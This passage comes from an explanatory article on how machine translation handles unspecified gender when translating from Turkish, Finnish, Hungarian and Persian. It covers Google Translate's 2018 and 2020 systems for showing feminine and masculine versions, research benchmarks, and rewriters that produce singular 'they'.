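GATE X-E cannot show how common the problem is. At least one person's gender is unspecified in 79% of its Turkish sentences, but that figure reflects how the researchers selected the sentences. A sentence could enter the set only if its original translation contained a gendered word, which excluded sentences where the translator had used only neutral wording, such as "they" or a repeated "the doctor". Johnson estimates that about 10% of Turkish queries to Google Translate allow both a feminine and a masculine translation. That estimate is a better guide to what users encounter,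 because it refers to their queries.

The annotators also had to treat each sentence as if it had no context, so they had to list "he" as valid even if the original translator knew the person was a woman. This is the right rule for testing a program that receives only the sentence, but not for one that receives the whole script.

### Following a person through a text

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) objects that templated sentences like those in WinoMT lack linguistic diversity. It proposes labelling each person in an English text as male, female or ambiguous, numbering each person, and then labelling every word in the Italian translation that shows that person's gender.

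One example is "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice." The Italian translation used the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" but the masculine "bravo" for "nice", though both describe the same person. A test that checks one job title per sentence would miss this, because the sentence has no job title and neither adjective is wrong by itself.

Similar labels could help with longer texts from Turkish or Finnish, where the only clue to a doctor's gender may be several sentences away from the pronoun. Zahraei and Emami's texts average about 13 words, and WinoMT and GATE X-E consist of separate sentences. Zahraei and Emami's results on the use of context also come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Murillo and colleagues tested newer models, but their Basque sentences contain no gender clues by design.

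## The 2018 change at Google Translate

Researchers can count pronouns because a translation program normally gives one translation of each sentence. On December 6, 2018, Google Translate began giving two translations for some queries. Anyone who typed "o bir doktor" on its website got both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Google calls these gender-specific translations.

The change covered translations of Turkish phrases and sentences into English, and of single English words into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. For example, "nurse" now produced both "enfermera" and "enfermero" in Spanish. For the single words, Google's engineers added gender information to the service's dictionary. The Turkish sentences needed a new system, because no dictionary can list every sentence people type.

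Kuczmarski, who announced the change, blamed the old bias on showing only one translation per query. When the model had to pick a single form, it repeated the biases in the translations it had learned from. Macduff Hughes, then the head of Google Translate, gave a fuller account in a January 2019 interview with The Verge, *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*. He also mentioned amplification, in which a male form used 60% to 70% of the time in the training texts is used 100% of the time in the output.

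Google considered several remedies. Barak Turovsky, a product director at the company, listed three at a 2020 conference, according to VentureBeat. The program could flip a coin, follow users' choices, or show several translations. A coin would give the wrong pronoun to about half of the people in every occupation. Following users could bring back the old problem, because if most chose "he" for doctors, the program would learn to write "he". Hughes also rejected random and 50:50 choices, and said the answer was "to give people more information".

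### Finding the queries that leave gender open

The new system first used a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, to decide whether a Turkish query left a person's gender open. This step was needed because offering two translations of a sentence about somebody's mother, for example, would be a mistake.

A list of pronouns, though simpler, would miss questions such as "Biliyor mu?", which has none. It would also pick out sentences that are not about a person, since "o" can mean "it" or "that", as in "o kitap" ("that book"). Word endings can also make a pronoun look almost like an unrelated word. *Gender-Aware Natural Language Translation* (Kuczmarski and Johnson, 2018), a technical description that Google published two months before the launch, contrasts "Ondan", which can mean "from him" or "from her", with "On-da", which means "at 10" and comes from "on", the Turkish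 word for ten.

The engineers instead trained the classifier on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated as gender-neutral or not. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to each short stretch of a text. It had to be fast as well as accurate, because users would have to wait for its result before the translation could start. "O bir doktor" is among the roughly 10% of Turkish queries that Johnson considered eligible for two translations.

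### Requesting a gender

The translation model then had to produce a feminine or a masculine version on request. To teach it this, the engineers sorted their training data by the English half of each sentence pair. They looked for pronouns such as "she" and "himself" and for other gendered words such as "mother" and "father". Kuczmarski and Johnson give the results for one Turkish–English collection, and the last column converts their percentages into numbers of pairs:

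| Gendered words in the English sentence | Share of pairs | In a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine only | 1.34% | 13,400 |
| Feminine only | 0.48% | 4,800 |
| Both | 0.08% | 800 |
| None | 98.10% | 981,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the pairs had any gendered word, and the masculine ones outnumbered the feminine ones by almost three to one. These figures do not show how often translators turned "o" into "he", because they include sentences that already mentioned a father or a mother in Turkish.

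If the English was feminine, the engineers put a short tag in front of the Turkish sentence to request a feminine translation. They put a different tag in front of the masculine examples. Google already used a similar tag in its multilingual systems to specify the language to translate into. Other researchers were trying related methods. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) added the speaker's gender to systems for several language pairs, which significantly improved the translations for some of them.

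The tag changes what the model learns from the same sentences. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 pairs with "o bir doktor" have "He" in English and 30 have "She". Without tags, the model does best by giving "He" a probability of 0.7, and its average penalty cannot fall below about 0.61. With tags, every "He" pair is marked masculine and every "She" pair feminine, so the model can predict the pronoun from the tag. As its probability for the right pronoun approaches 1, the penalty approaches zero. The model therefore learns to follow the tag, and "doktor" hardly affects the pronoun any more.

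During training, the human translation determines the tag. When someone uses the service, there is no human translation, so the system adds the tags itself to get both a masculine and a feminine translation.

The shortage of feminine examples could have made the model less reliable at producing feminine translations. The engineers therefore oversampled them, showing the model each feminine example more often. Matching the number of masculine examples would have meant using each feminine one about 2.8 times. Johnson says that the team tried various proportions, but not which one it chose. He reports that in Google's own tests, the final model produced the requested gender 99% of the time and translated untagged queries as well as before.

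### Comparing the two versions

For "o bir doktor", the system sends the model three requests. The feminine request returns "She is a doctor" and the masculine request returns "He is a doctor". The third request has no gender tag and returns the default translation. Google calls this request "ungendered", but the translation can still contain a gendered pronoun, which for a doctor had usually been "he".

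After a final check, the system shows the pair only if the feminine translation is feminine, the masculine one is masculine, and the two differ only in gender. "She wants to make everything her own" and "He wants to make everything his own" pass. "Yuan, did she actually say those words?" and "Yuan, did he really say those words?" fail because one uses "actually" and the other "really", although each would be a good translation on its own.

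Such differences arise because the model learned its feminine and masculine translations from different sentences. The rule covers even harmless synonyms, since a reader who saw "really" for a man and "actually" for a woman could reasonably wonder whether the Turkish words changed with gender. Some differences were more serious. Turovsky showed an example in which the system added gender to a genderless phrase and changed its meaning. He said this happens when a system is "laser-focused on gender".

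When a pair fails the check, the user gets only the default translation. A sentence that doesn't specify gender can therefore pass the classifier and still be translated only with "he". The system showed both versions for only about 60% of eligible queries, and Google replaced it in 2020.

### What the reader sees

When both translations appear, the program no longer has to choose a pronoun and leaves the choice to the reader. A sentence about a nurse is translated with the same two pronouns as one about a doctor, so neither a masculine default nor a stereotype affects the result.

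A Turkish speaker writing to an English friend about her own doctor knows whether to copy the "he" or the "she" version. Someone reading a stranger's message may not know which is right, but the two versions at least show that the Turkish didn't specify the doctor's gender.

According to Google's help page, *Get gendered translations*, the message "Translations are gender-specific" appears above the two versions, each of which has a gender label. The versions are in alphabetical order by label, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine", regardless of which form is more common or which one the old system would have chosen. The order can change with the language of the labels. Hungarian grammars, for instance, call the masculine "hímnemű" and the feminine "nőnemű", and with those labels the masculine would come first.

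A version of the page from June 2026 still describes the same message and order. Google adds that users who save a gender-specific translation must save both forms. The page also describes a second message, "Gender-specific translations are limited", for when the service may be able to show only one gender although others are possible.

The display works only if somebody looks at it and chooses. In a long article, they would have to choose at every pronoun whose gender the source sentence doesn't specify, though the rest of the article would often make it clear. Hughes gave the example of a Wikipedia article about a woman. Its English translation would probably be full of "he" and "him", like that of the Marie Curie biography. He thought this problem needed a completely different solution.

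### What the launch left out

Turkish was the only gender-neutral language with the new feature. Users who typed the Finnish "hän on lääkäri" or the Hungarian "ő egy orvos" still got only one English translation. Of the 12 languages Prates and colleagues had tested that year, the launch changed the results only for Turkish.

Even in Turkish, the tags could not cover every combination of genders. "O bir doktor ve o bir hemşire" means "He or she is a doctor, and he or she is a nurse", so it has four gendered translations. A single tag applies to the whole sentence, so the model could at best offer one version with two women and one with two men. The European Commission reports on an undated page that Google Translate gave only "He is a doctor, and she is a nurse", with the stereotypical pronoun for each person.

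When translating from English, Google Translate offered both feminine and masculine forms only for single words, which left out most of what people translate. More than two years after the launch, Kayser-Bril found that "developer" produced both "le développeur" and "la développeuse" in French, but "the developer" produced only the masculine form, as did even "the developer is a woman".

Eva Vanmassenhove, then a doctoral student at Dublin City University who worked on gender in machine translation, raised the same problem with Slator, a news site about the translation industry. In French and Spanish, she said, "I am a nurse" would still come out as feminine and "I am a surgeon" as masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" was masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" was feminine. She argued that the real difficulty was translating from English, not into it. That is true of French and Spanish,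 which mark gender more often than English does, but with Turkish the difficulty is translating into English.

The feature also worked only on the website. Price (2018), in *Google Translate Now Offers Gender-Specific Translations in Some Languages*, reported that Google expected to bring it to its iPhone and Android apps later. Programs that used Google's API, the interface for software developers, seem to have received only one version for longer. In *How can I get both gender specific translations?*, posted on a Google forum in May 2020, a developer named Alfred S asked why the API returned only a masculine translation for English and Spanish when the website showed two. This is one user's report, but if the API treated Turkish the same way, it could explain how Ciora and colleagues could still count single pronouns in April 2021.

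Both versions were also binary. Google offered no translation with singular "they", although Kuczmarski wrote that the company was already thinking about non-binary gender.

### What prompted the change

People had complained for years about how Google Translate handled gender. In his other article on automated translation, Kayser-Bril recounts that Twitter users in the early 2010s were outraged that the service had translated "men" in "men should clean the kitchen" as the German word for "women". *Google Translate's Gender Problem* (2013), an article reposted by Llengües i llengua, reported similar criticism from Londa Schiebinger, who ran a project on gender and innovation at Stanford University. She attributed the bias toward masculine forms to the texts Google's system learned from.

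The Turkish examples became widely known in late November 2017. Zhou's *Is your software racist?* reports that Emre Şarbak, a technology executive in St. Louis, had noticed the pattern while translating Turkish phrases. The news site Quartz arranged such translations as a poem. Most of its lines fit the stereotypes, with "he is hard working" followed by "she is lazy", but it also included "he is a secretary" and "he is a belly dancer". It paired "she is beautiful" with "he is very beautiful", an early case of an extra word changing the pronoun to "he".

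The writer Alex Shams posted Turkish examples on Twitter on November 27, and Taika Dahlbom posted Finnish ones the next day. Mashable's *Google Translate might have a gender problem* (2017) reported on both a year before the launch, and a Google spokesperson replied that the company was "actively researching how to mitigate these effects".

Prates and colleagues posted a preprint of their study on September 6, 2018, three months before Google's announcement, and news outlets in several countries covered it. In a later version, they welcomed the change and noted that Google's explanation was very similar to their own conclusions. But Google had not cited any particular study, and the researchers wrote that they "cannot know for sure" whether theirs had affected the decision.

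The dates make it unlikely that the preprint started the work. Kuczmarski and Johnson published their description on October 8, 32 days after the preprint, and it contained all three parts of the system and the counts from the training data. Google would probably have needed longer than that to design the system from scratch. The press coverage could still have influenced when Google launched the system, or how much of the announcement was about bias.

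Public criticism continued until the launch. On November 16, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2018), a civil liberties organization, published a list of English job titles for which Google Translate had given masculine or stereotyped Spanish translations. It suggested showing users both the feminine and the masculine translation, and called this "a very simple change in the user interface". Google had described such a system more than a month earlier. Turovsky later agreed that the idea sounded very simple, but said it had required three new machine learning models.

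That November, news media reported that Gmail's Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, would no longer suggest gendered pronouns. In his interview, Hughes attributed the change in Google Translate partly to wider concern about bias in machine learning. His other reason was that many users were learning a language and wanted to see different ways to say something, so his team had long known it needed to show more than one translation.

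## Rewriting the finished translation

Google's 2018 system produced its feminine and masculine translations separately, and when their wording did not match, users saw only one. Johnson (2020) reported in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that this happened for up to 40% of the queries that should have had two translations. The method was also hard to extend, because each new source language needed its own classifier and a lot of training data.

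The system that replaced it in April 2020 makes a single translation and then edits it. If "o bir doktor" comes out as "He is a doctor", a second program, called a rewriter, turns that into "She is a doctor". Since the second version is an edited copy of the first, the two should differ only in gender, without unrelated changes such as "really" becoming "actually".

Google used the new system to translate into English from Turkish and added Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. On the same day, it began showing two translations for sentences from English to Spanish, its most popular language pair, but it used the older method for these. Rewriting suits English because English shows gender mostly in pronouns. In Spanish, a rewriter turning "el doctor está cansado" (the doctor is tired) into "la doctora está cansada" has to change the article, the noun and the adjective.

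### Translating before looking for gender

The 2018 system examined the Turkish sentence before translating it. The new system translates first and then checks whether the English specifies a gender that the source did not. If it does, the rewriter produces a version with the other gender, and a final check confirms that the two versions differ only in gender.

This order makes the classifier unnecessary. Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian have no word for "he", so a "he" in the English translation has no direct equivalent in the source. Either another source word, such as the word for "father", required it, or the translation model chose it. Johnson does not explain how the system distinguishes these cases.

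The first translation still comes from an ordinary model, with its masculine default and stereotypes. The rewriter adds the missing form but does not change how the model chooses the first one. If a later step fails and the user sees only the first translation, a doctor is still likely to be "he" and a nurse "she".

### Training pairs made by swapping pronouns

To train the rewriter, the engineers needed millions of pairs of English sentences that differed only in gender. No such collection existed, so they made one from ordinary English text. A program took each sentence and swapped its masculine pronouns for feminine ones, or the reverse.

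Most swaps are simple. "He" always becomes "she", and "himself" becomes "herself". But "her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers", depending on the job the word does in the sentence. "She took her umbrella" therefore has two candidates:

- He took him umbrella.
- He took his umbrella.

The program used a language model trained on millions of English sentences to calculate how probable each candidate was, and kept the more probable one. The choice between "took his umbrella" and "took him umbrella" is easy because only the first is ordinary English. It is harder for a sentence like "I saw her duck", because "I saw him duck" and "I saw his duck" are both good English with different meanings.

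A syntactic parser, a program that analyzes the grammar of a sentence, could also have made the choice. Johnson preferred the language model because it learns from plain text, while a parser needs sentences that people have labeled in each language.

Every swapped pair gave the engineers two training examples, one from masculine to feminine and one from feminine to masculine. The old system had too few feminine translations, but the new training data had equally many examples in each direction. The data contained no Turkish or Finnish, so one English rewriter could serve all four source languages.

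The engineers used the pairs to train a small neural network with a single layer, varying the punctuation and capitalization so that it would also work on untidy text. Johnson reports that it produced the requested gender 99% of the time, the same rate as the 2018 model.

### What Google's figures mean

Google measured the improvement with a score called bias reduction. It compares how often translations contained an unsupported gender before and after the change:

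bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

In Johnson's example, the rate falls from 90% to 45%, a bias reduction of 50%. A fall from 10% to 5% would give the same score, so the score does not show how much bias remains.

The new system reduced bias by at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. For Turkish, it reduced bias by 95%, compared with 60% for the 2018 system. The 60% figure is consistent with the earlier problem of eligible queries receiving only one translation. If 100 Turkish queries left gender open and the original service chose a gender in all of them, the 2018 system would still have chosen one in 40 and the new system in 5. The new system would therefore have removed seven-eighths of the bias that remained in the 2018 system.

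Johnson also reports an average precision of 97%, meaning that when the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Precision matters because a program could achieve a perfect bias reduction by offering two versions of every sentence with a pronoun, but some of those versions would be wrong, such as "My mother has made his decision".

These figures give a rough idea of what users saw. By Johnson's 2018 estimate, about 100 of every 1,000 Turkish queries leave gender open. At 95%, about 95 of them would get both versions and 5 would get one. If the average precision held for Turkish, the system would also show two versions for about 3 queries that should have had only one.

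All these figures come from Google's own tests, and Johnson does not report how many queries the company used or how it selected them. Offering both a feminine and a masculine version also counts as a complete solution under the definition of bias, although neither version leaves the person's gender open.

### When the English text is enough

A rewriter that is given only the English translation cannot check what the Turkish sentence specified. In their GATE X-E paper, Rarrick and colleagues worked out when this matters.

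Rewriting is easiest when pronouns are the only gendered words in the English, the source has no gendered nouns, nothing outside the sentence reveals anyone's gender, and everyone whose gender is unspecified may be given the same one. The program can then replace every gendered pronoun without checking the source, because the source cannot have specified the gender of any of them.

The task becomes harder if two people may have different genders. Rarrick and colleagues use the sentence "She gave him her umbrella", translated from any gender-neutral language. If the umbrella belongs to the giver, two people with three options each make 3 × 3, or nine, versions:

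| | Receiver: her | Receiver: him | Receiver: them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Giver: she** | She gave her her umbrella | She gave him her umbrella | She gave them her umbrella |
| **Giver: he** | He gave her his umbrella | He gave him his umbrella | He gave them his umbrella |
| **Giver: they** | They gave her their umbrella | They gave him their umbrella | They gave them their umbrella |

Changing every pronoun to the same gender produces only the three versions on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. These are the hardest to read, since a reader of "He gave him his umbrella" can't tell whose umbrella it was. To produce the other six, a program has to work out that "her" refers to the giver, not the receiver. This task, called coreference resolution, is harder than replacing words, but a program can attempt it using only the English.

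When a translation contains a gendered noun, the English alone may not show which rewrites are valid. "He asked his sister if she would visit" has nine valid versions if the Turkish has "Kardeşine" (his or her sibling) but only three if it has "Kız kardeşine" (his or her sister). A program therefore has to find the Turkish word that was translated as "sister" and check whether it specifies a woman.

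The rewriting program also has to connect "she" with the sister. A program that made every feminine pronoun masculine would write "He asked his sister if he would visit", which seems to mean that a man asked whether he himself would visit. Rewriting also requires a much larger vocabulary than a handful of pronouns.

Occasionally, an English sentence looks easy to rewrite because it does not show that the source specifies a gender. A rewriter that saw only the English would turn "He is a scholar to the core" into "She is a scholar to the core", although Rarrick and colleagues count "bilim adamı" in the Turkish original as male. Only 36 of the 5,828 sentences in their collection seem to be of this kind, and 33 of those are Hungarian.

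A program that rewrites one sentence at a time makes the same mistake when an earlier sentence shows that the person in "o bir doktor" is somebody's mother.

### Rewriting with singular "they"

The rewriting described so far switches between "he" and "she". In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) built a rewriter that replaces both with singular "they". The researchers, who included Johnson, named translation from languages such as Turkish as an obvious use for it.

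In one of their examples, "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" becomes the neutral "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". The program has to change "grows" to "grow", because its subject is now "they", but keep "is", because its subject is still "dream". Swapping "he" and "she" requires no verb changes, since both take the same verb forms.

Their program first uses fixed rules to replace "he" and "she" with "they" and words such as "fireman" with neutral ones. A parser then finds the verbs whose subject was "he" or "she", and another set of rules changes their endings. When a pronoun has two possible replacements, such as "their" or "them" for "her", the program tries both and uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to choose the more probable sentence.

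The researchers also used this program to create training data, much as Google had done by swapping pronouns. They started with 100 million sentences from Wikipedia and kept the 15 million that had feminine or masculine pronouns but not both. The program rewrote these, and the researchers trained a neural network on the results. They wanted the network to do in one step what the program did in several, and to handle unfamiliar sentences better.

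They tested both on 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, films and jokes, which people had rewritten by hand. The word error rate, roughly the share of words that would need correcting, was 0.63% for the program and 0.99% for the network. Leaving the sentences unchanged would have given 12.40%.

The program and the network made different mistakes. The program turned one sentence into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", because the parser had missed the second verb. The network got that sentence right, although it had learned from the program's output. Nearly half of the network's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and symbols, which are rare in Wikipedia. For example, it turned "their job" into "theirjob".

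Both made more mistakes with feminine sentences. "Her" can correspond to either "their" or "them", and GPT-2 sometimes favored the wrong one. Masculine sentences avoid this problem because "his" corresponds to "their" and "him" to "them". Also, about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine. The researchers added gender-swapped copies to compensate, but thought that more genuine feminine sentences would have helped.

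The rewriter is meant only for sentences about one person, so it does not address the umbrella sentence. *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) describes a similar program that uses grammatical analysis to choose between "their" and "them", then uses a language model to correct errors.

### From "they" back to "he" and "she"

Rarrick and colleagues found a way to use the neutral version as an intermediate step. The reason it works is visible in a list of English pronouns:

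| Role in the sentence | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | she | he | they |
| Object | her | him | them |
| Before a noun | her | his | their |
| On its own | hers | his | theirs |
| Reflexive | herself | himself | themselves |

"Her" appears twice in the feminine column and "his" twice in the masculine one, but the five neutral words are all different. A program can therefore use the neutral word to find the right row and look up the feminine or masculine form without guessing.

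The neutral version of "The teacher compared my poem with one of his" ends in "theirs", so "his" is the form used without a noun after it, and the feminine version must end in "hers". The program puts "hers" into the original translation. It uses the neutral version only for "her" and "his", because the other pronouns each have a single counterpart.

The researchers made the neutral version with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general language model from OpenAI. They told it to change all gendered pronouns to singular "they" and change nothing else. In one test they gave it only this instruction, and in another they added five examples.

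In the input sentence of one example, the Japanese film director Satoshi Kon, who was a man, died shortly before "her 47th birthday". The example fits the researchers' rule about names, but a translation service that followed the rule would offer "her" for a well-known man.

They compared GPT-3.5 with the program by Sun and colleagues on the GATE X-E sentences whose only gendered words were pronouns. These were 2,654 of the 5,828 sentences, or about 46%. The table gives the share of neutral versions that matched the annotators' exactly:

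| Source language | Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5, instruction only | GPT-3.5 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.2% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Hungarian | 96.1% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Finnish | 95.2% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Persian | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.8% |

With examples, GPT-3.5 did better in every language, though the gain was less than one percentage point for Hungarian. The older program still had higher BLEU scores, which reward partial matches, and lower word error rates in every language but Turkish. GPT-3.5 got fewer sentences wrong but tended to change more words in the ones it got wrong.

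Many of GPT-3.5's errors had nothing to do with gender. For example, it changed "older than I" to "older than me" and, in another sentence, replaced the name Jim with "they". It also sometimes treated a sentence as needing no change, returning only the word "none" for "He has no capacity to be a teacher". When it had the instruction but no examples, unrelated changes and missing rewrites like these made up 114 of its 169 errors.

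The feminine and masculine versions were 98.4% to 99.5% accurate, which was higher than the neutral versions they depended on. The program builds them from the original translation, so an unrelated change in the neutral version does not carry over. Verbs are not a problem either, because "he" and "she" take the same endings.

These results are from 2023, and newer language models may do better. They cover only the easiest type of sentence, in which everyone is changed to the same gender. Rarrick and colleagues did not test their method on sentences such as the one about the sister. The method also cannot start from a translation that already has "they", because the English may not show whether the word means one person or several, and finding out requires checking the source.

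### One sentence at a time

Google's 2020 system also had a limit that its bias reduction scores did not capture. Farkas and Németh were studying Hungarian when the feature arrived, and on August 7, 2020 they tried it out. "Ő egy orvos" by itself produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". When they entered the same words as the first of six short sentences, Google Translate gave only one version:

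| Hungarian | Google Translate, August 2020 |
|---|---|
| ő egy orvos | he is a doctor |
| ő konferenciát szervez | he is organizing a conference |
| ő erős | he is strong |
| ő egy bébiszitter | she is a babysitter |
| ő főz | she cooks |
| ő szép | she is beautiful |

All the old stereotypes still appeared when a user added a second sentence. The function for translating whole documents also gave only one gender. This is a serious gap, because people rarely translate an article or an email one sentence at a time. Johnson had written in April that Google planned to extend the work to documents.

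The number of combinations makes this difficult. Six sentences about six different people have 2⁶, or 64, versions with "he" and "she" alone. Six sentences about one person have only two, but the program has to detect that they are all about the same person, which it cannot do if it treats each sentence separately.

Farkas and Németh also noted that the feature worked for Hungarian only when the target language was English. Translations into Spanish or French still gave only one gender.

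### Where both forms appear today

The feature reached Google Translate's iPhone app in 2021, three years after it reached the website. XDA Developers, a technology news site, listed the same languages as in 2020: Turkish, Finnish, Persian and Hungarian into English, and English into Spanish. An older copy of Google's help page told users to open the service in a browser such as Chrome or Firefox, but the copy from June 2026 no longer has that instruction.

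On the current page, Google says users can get two translations of single words in "several languages", and of short phrases and sentences in "fewer languages", but does not name the languages. It says more are "coming soon", as it did in the older copy. According to the page, the feature is still limited to short texts and does not work with all of the service's options.

In tests of languages outside the list, translations mostly gave only one gender. A personal blog post, *The gender of Japanese doctors* (2024), reports that Google Translate turned Japanese sentences without a pronoun into "he is a famous doctor" and "she is a famous nurse". The blogger got both forms in some other cases, so the service may have partly covered Japanese.

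Rózsavári (2026), in *La representación de género en la traducción automática*, tested translation from Hungarian into Spanish and never got two versions. Of 50 jobs that she considered traditionally male, positions of authority, technical or professional, all but fashion designer came out with "él" (he). Of 24 jobs associated with women, 22 came out with "ella" (she), although five of those had the Hungarian ending "-nő" (woman).

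She also tried 50 activities, and 34 of them got "él". Sweeping, washing dishes and ironing got "él", while cooking, sewing and dancing got "ella". Even two forms of the same verb got different pronouns. "Vásárol", which she explains as doing the household shopping, got "él", and "vásárolgat", browsing the shops for pleasure, got "ella". The article does not date the tests, but a footnote cites a web page she consulted in September 2024.

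Some of the Spanish looks like a translation from English. A maintenance worker in the Hungarian source became "un hombre de mantenimiento" ("a man of maintenance"), which probably comes from the English "maintenance man". If the service translated through English, a rewriter that produces both the "he" and "she" versions in English does not help someone who receives only the Spanish.

Zahraei's 2025 test included Turkish, Finnish and Persian, three of the languages the feature covered, and Google Translate still mostly used "he". That does not prove that Google had withdrawn the feature, because the texts mentioned two people and often ran to more than one sentence, and in 2020 the service had given only one version for texts of that kind.

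Google has since begun to change the models behind the service. *Gemini now powers Google Translate's "Advanced" mode* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the app began offering some iPhone users a choice between a "Fast" mode and an "Advanced" mode based on Gemini, Google's general language model. 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for 'Advanced' or 'Fast' translations* describes "Advanced" as the default. According to Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*, "Advanced" at first worked only between English and French and between English and Spanish. Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian were therefore not affected, but English to Spanish was one of the pairs with two translations.

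A later update brought Gemini to translations between English and nearly 20 other languages, starting in the United States and India. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* mentions better handling of idioms and slang but not gender, and the reports on the "Advanced" mode do not mention it either. The 2018 method depended on a model trained with gender tags, but a rewriter can edit any model's English output, so changing models would not have forced Google to give up the feature for translations into English.

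The help page from June 2026 is more recent than the "Advanced" mode and still describes the feature, so Google seems to have kept it for at least some languages. The page does not name the languages or models, so users can find out whether a language pair is covered only by entering a short sentence such as "hän on lääkäri" and seeing whether one or two translations appear.

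## Neutral wording, context and asking the user

If a system offers both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor", the user has to choose one, and nobody is there to do that when a program translates customer messages overnight. English can also leave gender open, as in "They are a doctor". Other remedies are to look for the person's gender in the rest of the text or to ask the user.

### Singular "they" and "he/she"

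In "They are a doctor", the words "a doctor" show that "they" means one person, but many sentences have no such clue. Rarrick and colleagues change "He was the oldest" to "They were the oldest", which could also describe a group. Their neutral version of the sentence about the will, "Their father left them the house in his will", sounds as if several children inherited the house together.

Singular "they" keeps the gender open, as the source does, but can hide whether the pronoun refers to one person or several. Turkish distinguishes the two with "o" and "onlar", Finnish with "hän" and "he", and Hungarian with "ő" and "ők".

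This matters more when a text mentions two people. In one of the Turkish texts by Zahraei and Emami, Sally and Adam are rivals, and "o" runs faster. "They run faster" would mean that both do. The researchers use "One runs faster" instead, though they concede such wording can be less fluent. GPT-4 and Google Translate both wrote "He runs faster."

Systems seldom use "they" unless someone tells them to. Google Translate used it in less than 1% of the texts that left gender open. GPT-4 used it in 13%, but that figure is hard to interpret because Zahraei and Emami classified these cases as references to both people. ChatGPT never used singular "they" in the six languages that Ghosh and Caliskan tested. The chat models in these tests date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

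"He/she" makes it clear that the pronoun refers to one person. One version of the European Commission's eTranslation picked it up from legal translators, but Markus Foti, who heads the team, told Kayser-Bril that making every model use such double forms would be impractical. The output would be hard to read, especially in languages that mark gender in word endings. Even in English, "He/she told his/her patient that he/she would be late" is tiring to read and doesn't show who would be late.

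"He/she" also mentions only men and women. Engadget's *Google is working to remove gender bias in its translations* reported that Google was considering non-binary gender in 2018, but its 2020 system still produced one feminine and one masculine version, and its help page from June 2026 describes the same two forms. However, Johnson, one of the engineers, helped build the 2021 rewriter that produces singular "they".

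### When the noun or adjective needs a gender

Spanish and French have no widely accepted equivalent of singular "they", and a neutral pronoun would not be enough anyway. A Spanish translator can drop the pronoun from "o bir doktor", but still has to write "doctor" or "doctora". To stay neutral, the translator has to use a different word or rephrase the sentence.

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, examined how 21 systems translated English adjectives about people into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. They found five ways in which a translation could avoid choosing between masculine and feminine:

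| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| An adjective with the same form for everyone | Spanish "fuerte" for "fit" |
| A phrase that does not change with gender | Spanish "en forma" for "fit" |
| The neuter form, where the language has one | Czech "nesmyslné" for "nonsensical" |
| The English word, left as it is | "fit" in a Spanish sentence |
| Both endings | Spanish "musculos(o/a)" for "fit" |

None of these is perfect. Czech and Icelandic speakers do not usually use the neuter for people, and writing both endings still offers only the masculine and the feminine.

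To test whether systems use such wording when it is needed, the researchers wrote pairs of English sentences that differed only in whether the context revealed the person's gender. For example, if someone says "You're stubborn" to "him", the stubborn person is a man, but if the speaker says "I'm stubborn", the gender is open. A system that used the context would give more neutral translations of the second sentence.

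No system did so with "I" or "you". The share of neutral translations never changed by more than three percentage points in any language, and most systems used the masculine more often instead. Singular "they" had an effect in only five cases. Claude 3.5 raised its neutral share in Icelandic from 22% to 40%, mainly by writing both endings. One other system in Icelandic and three in Czech raised theirs by seven or eight points. Singular "they" had no effect in Spanish, although the adjectives in the test typically had neutral synonyms that a human translator could easily have found.

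About 39% of the Spanish translations were neutral even when the English specified the person's gender, because many Spanish adjectives have the same form for men and women. A neutral translation is therefore weak evidence that a system was designed to avoid specifying gender.

French translations of singular "they" can also get the number wrong. In *FairTranslate* (2025), language models translated 246 English sentences containing the pronoun and often used a French plural for it. With linguistic guidance in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B used a singular pronoun in short sentences, but it chose "il" (he) or "elle" (she). A Turkish sentence translated into French through English could therefore lose its neutral pronoun in the second step, even if the English was neutral.

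Schenkel, Mello and colleagues (2024), in *UnbIAs*, added neutral forms to Google Translate's output with a separate program. The program keeps the structure of Google's translation of an English sentence but replaces words whose gender is wrong. It does this with constrained beam search, which forces certain words into the output. If the English gives no indication of gender, another part of the program produces a feminine, a masculine and a neutral version.

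The correction step raised gender accuracy only from 68.75 to 70.09, but the abstract gives no score for the neutral versions. In languages such as Portuguese, a neutral version may need a newly coined ending, like the "-e" in "todes" (everyone), which many readers would find unfamiliar. UnbIAs also starts from English, so if an earlier step has already turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor", nothing in the English would prompt the program to offer a neutral form.

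### What the rest of the text can settle

A program that reads a whole document may not need neutral wording, because another part of the document may show the person's gender. The strongest clue is a word the source uses for the person, such as "anne" (mother) or "kadın" (woman). This word can come after the pronoun, so a program that translates one sentence at a time may write "he" before it reaches the clue.

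Some words that look like clues to a person's gender do not reveal it. An English reader who later finds "her mother" knows that the person is a woman or girl, but the Turkish "annesi" can mean either "her mother" or "his mother". Similarly, "kocası" can mean "her husband" or "his husband". Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal did not count it as a clue, because men can have husbands too.

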